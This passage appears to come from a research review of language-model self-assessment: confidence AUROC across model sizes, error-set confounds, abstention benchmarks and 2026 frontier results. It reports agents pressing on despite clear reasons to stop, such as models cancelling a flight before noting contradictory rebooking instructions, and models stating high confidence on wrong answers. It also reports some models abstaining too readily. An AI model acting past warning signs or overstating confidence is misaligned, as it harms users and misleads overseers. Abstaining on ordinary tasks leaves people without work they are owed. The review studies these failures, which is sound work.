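Hu's figures suggest that a useful signal appears somewhere between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and then stops improving. The plateau is uncertain. Each figure rests on 200 questions, and a model that gets 92% of them right makes only 16 errors, so an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. Hu also reports 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge in another comparison. On TruthfulQA, the largest model reached only 0.67. Models trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did no better, at 0.64 to 0.73.

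Some studies find that self-assessment improves steadily with model size. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which scores confidence by how much a model hedges and checks itself while reasoning, reports an AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen3-4B and 0.84 for GPT-OSS-120B. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a rise from 0.59 to 0.67 between the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, using its best method. *BAS* (2026) reports that larger and more accurate models had lower calibration error and a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve, but higher accuracy alone can improve both measures.

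*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that also process images, AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 depending on how the researchers measured confidence, while model size and generation had little effect. In their survey of metacognition in language models, Liu and colleagues see a general link between size and self-assessment, but note that the evidence comes from few data points and that in some families the smallest reasoning model judges itself best.

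### Stronger models make different errors

AUROCs from models of different accuracy aren't directly comparable, because the models make different errors. Ding and colleagues noticed this problem in image classifiers, and it affects all these comparisons across sizes.

Suppose a small model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Of its 40 errors, 30 are guesses with lower confidence than any right answer, and 10 are false beliefs with the same confidence as the right answers. Its AUROC is (30 × 1 + 10 × 0.5)/40 = 0.875. A larger model has learned 20 of the facts that the small one guessed at, and is as confident in them as in its other right answers. It still has 10 guesses and 10 false beliefs, so its AUROC falls to 0.75, even though its confidence in each remaining error is the same as the small model's. If it had corrected the 10 false beliefs instead, its AUROC would have been 1. A flat AUROC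 across model sizes could therefore hide either an improvement or a decline in self-assessment.

Strong models also make very few errors on which to test their self-assessment. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.920 for a DeepSeek model, based on nine errors, and 0.959 for Claude Sonnet, based on eight. Rewording the confidence prompt lowered Sonnet's AUROC to as little as 0.909. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three further samples, as one would expect of false beliefs. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), one GPT model made no errors in 108 trials, so its AUROC was undefined.

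The shortage of errors also makes self-assessment harder to train as models learn more. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) point out that strong models get few existing questions wrong, which leaves a correctness probe little to learn from. New questions are expensive, and they put the cost of GPQA, a set of 398 very hard science questions, at about $120,000. They therefore impair a copy of the model, either by switching off random parts of it or by making it unlearn easy facts. They train a probe on the copy's hidden states and then use it on the original. These probes were better calibrated on hard questions than probes trained on the unimpaired model.

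Several designs avoid the changing set of errors. One compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, though this discards the questions where the stronger model's extra knowledge shows. Another has every model judge the same finished answers. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) comes close to this by using seven models to detect errors in fixed texts, though the models were judging text written by others, which isn't self-assessment. Across an eighteen-fold range of model sizes, AUROC differed by only 2.3 percentage points.

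*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) controlled how hard each question was by using simple comparisons, such as differences in contrast, and setting the size of the difference. That size alone predicted whether the model was right with an AUROC of 0.881. Adding the model's confidence raised the AUROC to 0.914, and in a task about shapes it raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.810. Confidence therefore carried some information beyond difficulty. Applying the same design to models of several sizes would show whether that extra information grows with model size.

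### Models with similar accuracy

Comparing models that are about equally accurate removes part of the problem. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested three small commercial models on marking students' work:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 91.7% | 0.857 |
| Gemini Lite | 89.5% | 0.678 |
| GPT Nano | 88.2% | 0.757 |

Gemini Lite used only three confidence values and gave nearly the same one every time. Its low score may therefore reflect how it reports confidence more than its ability to assess its own answers.

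Models of similar accuracy can also differ in their estimates of their own overall accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) inferred these estimates from how often models passed a decision to a person. The models' actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%, but they behaved as if it were anywhere from 76% to 97%.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) comes closest to comparing model sizes at equal accuracy. It measures how much more often a model withdraws its wrong answers than its right ones. On one group of tasks, Qwen models of different sizes were about equally accurate, but this difference was smaller in the larger models. It grew with size in the GPT-5.4 family and stayed at about 17 to 18 percentage points in Gemma. If size improved self-assessment by itself, the difference should have changed in the same direction in all three families.

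However, equally accurate models can differ in how severe their errors are, so they may also differ in how easy those errors are to notice. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) found clear differences in error severity in 85 of 210 pairs of models, all with nearly equal accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral 14B, for example, had identical accuracy but very different mixtures of minor and serious errors.

### Knowing when not to act

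Questions that no model should answer avoid this difficulty, because the right response is the same for every model. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues published in 2025, contains about 35,000 such questions, including some with false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science.

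Reasoning models can still assess themselves to some extent. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four of them on four sets of questions. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%, and in all 16 combinations the model abstained more often on questions it had answered wrongly than on those it had answered correctly. Reasoning training may therefore make models more reluctant to abstain without removing the information they need to judge when they should.

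For agents, abstaining means leaving a task undone or asking for clarification. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. Each pair has an ordinary task and a copy with one change that gives the agent a reason not to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. Across 17 models, agents handled 80.6% of the ordinary tasks correctly but abstained on only 59.1% of the altered ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

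The 21-point gap partly measures a bias towards acting, so it doesn't show that abstaining is inherently harder. An agent that always acts would score 100% on acting and 0% on abstaining. Claude Opus 4.7 had the opposite bias, scoring 76.5% on acting and 79.0% on abstaining.

If acting on an ordinary task counts as a hit and acting on an altered one as a false alarm, d' measures how well a model tells the two kinds of task apart, separately from its overall tendency to act. The average scores give a d' of about 1.1. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.7% on acting and 43.6% on abstaining, which gives a d' of 1.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5% and 65.4%, which gives 1.7. The stronger Gemini model was therefore better at telling the tasks apart, not just more cautious. This pattern didn't hold for newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models, which improved at acting but got worse at abstaining.

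Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are largely independent, partly because a model that completed the ordinary task in a pair was slightly less likely to abstain on the altered one (average correlation −0.10). A bias towards attempting a particular task could also produce this result, because the model would attempt both versions, passing the ordinary one and failing the altered one. This would lower the correlation even if the underlying skills are related.

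In many failures, the agent already had the information it needed. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown the agent that reason. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

### Frontier models in 2026

Among recent models, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones varies greatly with the task and the form of the answer. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions had an AUROC of 0.895, and Kev 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, had 0.784. The small model can be about as reliable as the large one if it answers far fewer questions. When either was at least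 90% confident, it was wrong about 3% of the time, but GPT-6 Luna Decisions was that confident on 979 of its 1,271 answers and Kev 4B on only 199 of 1,273.

On a legal test in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the text-generating version of GPT-6 Luna chose an option 60% of the time when none was correct, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Its stated confidence still had some value, because withholding every answer below 90% removed many of these errors. But finding that threshold required graded examples, and most users never ask for a confidence figure.

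On an unfamiliar task, a model can be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify a teenager's writing. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. This is one narrow task, and a model with little evidence to work with can be expected to have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

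Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,000 questions they shouldn't be able to answer, about invented people, events after their training, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. Scores for epistemic honesty ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. The score combines how often a model holds back, how often it avoids an unqualified false answer and how well its confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer. Nearly all the models did almost perfectly on a separate test of ability, which involved finding facts in a document. They report that ability on this test didn't explain the differences in honesty, but the results varied too little to have much chance of doing so. A model could also get full marks on the first two parts of the honesty score by declining every question.
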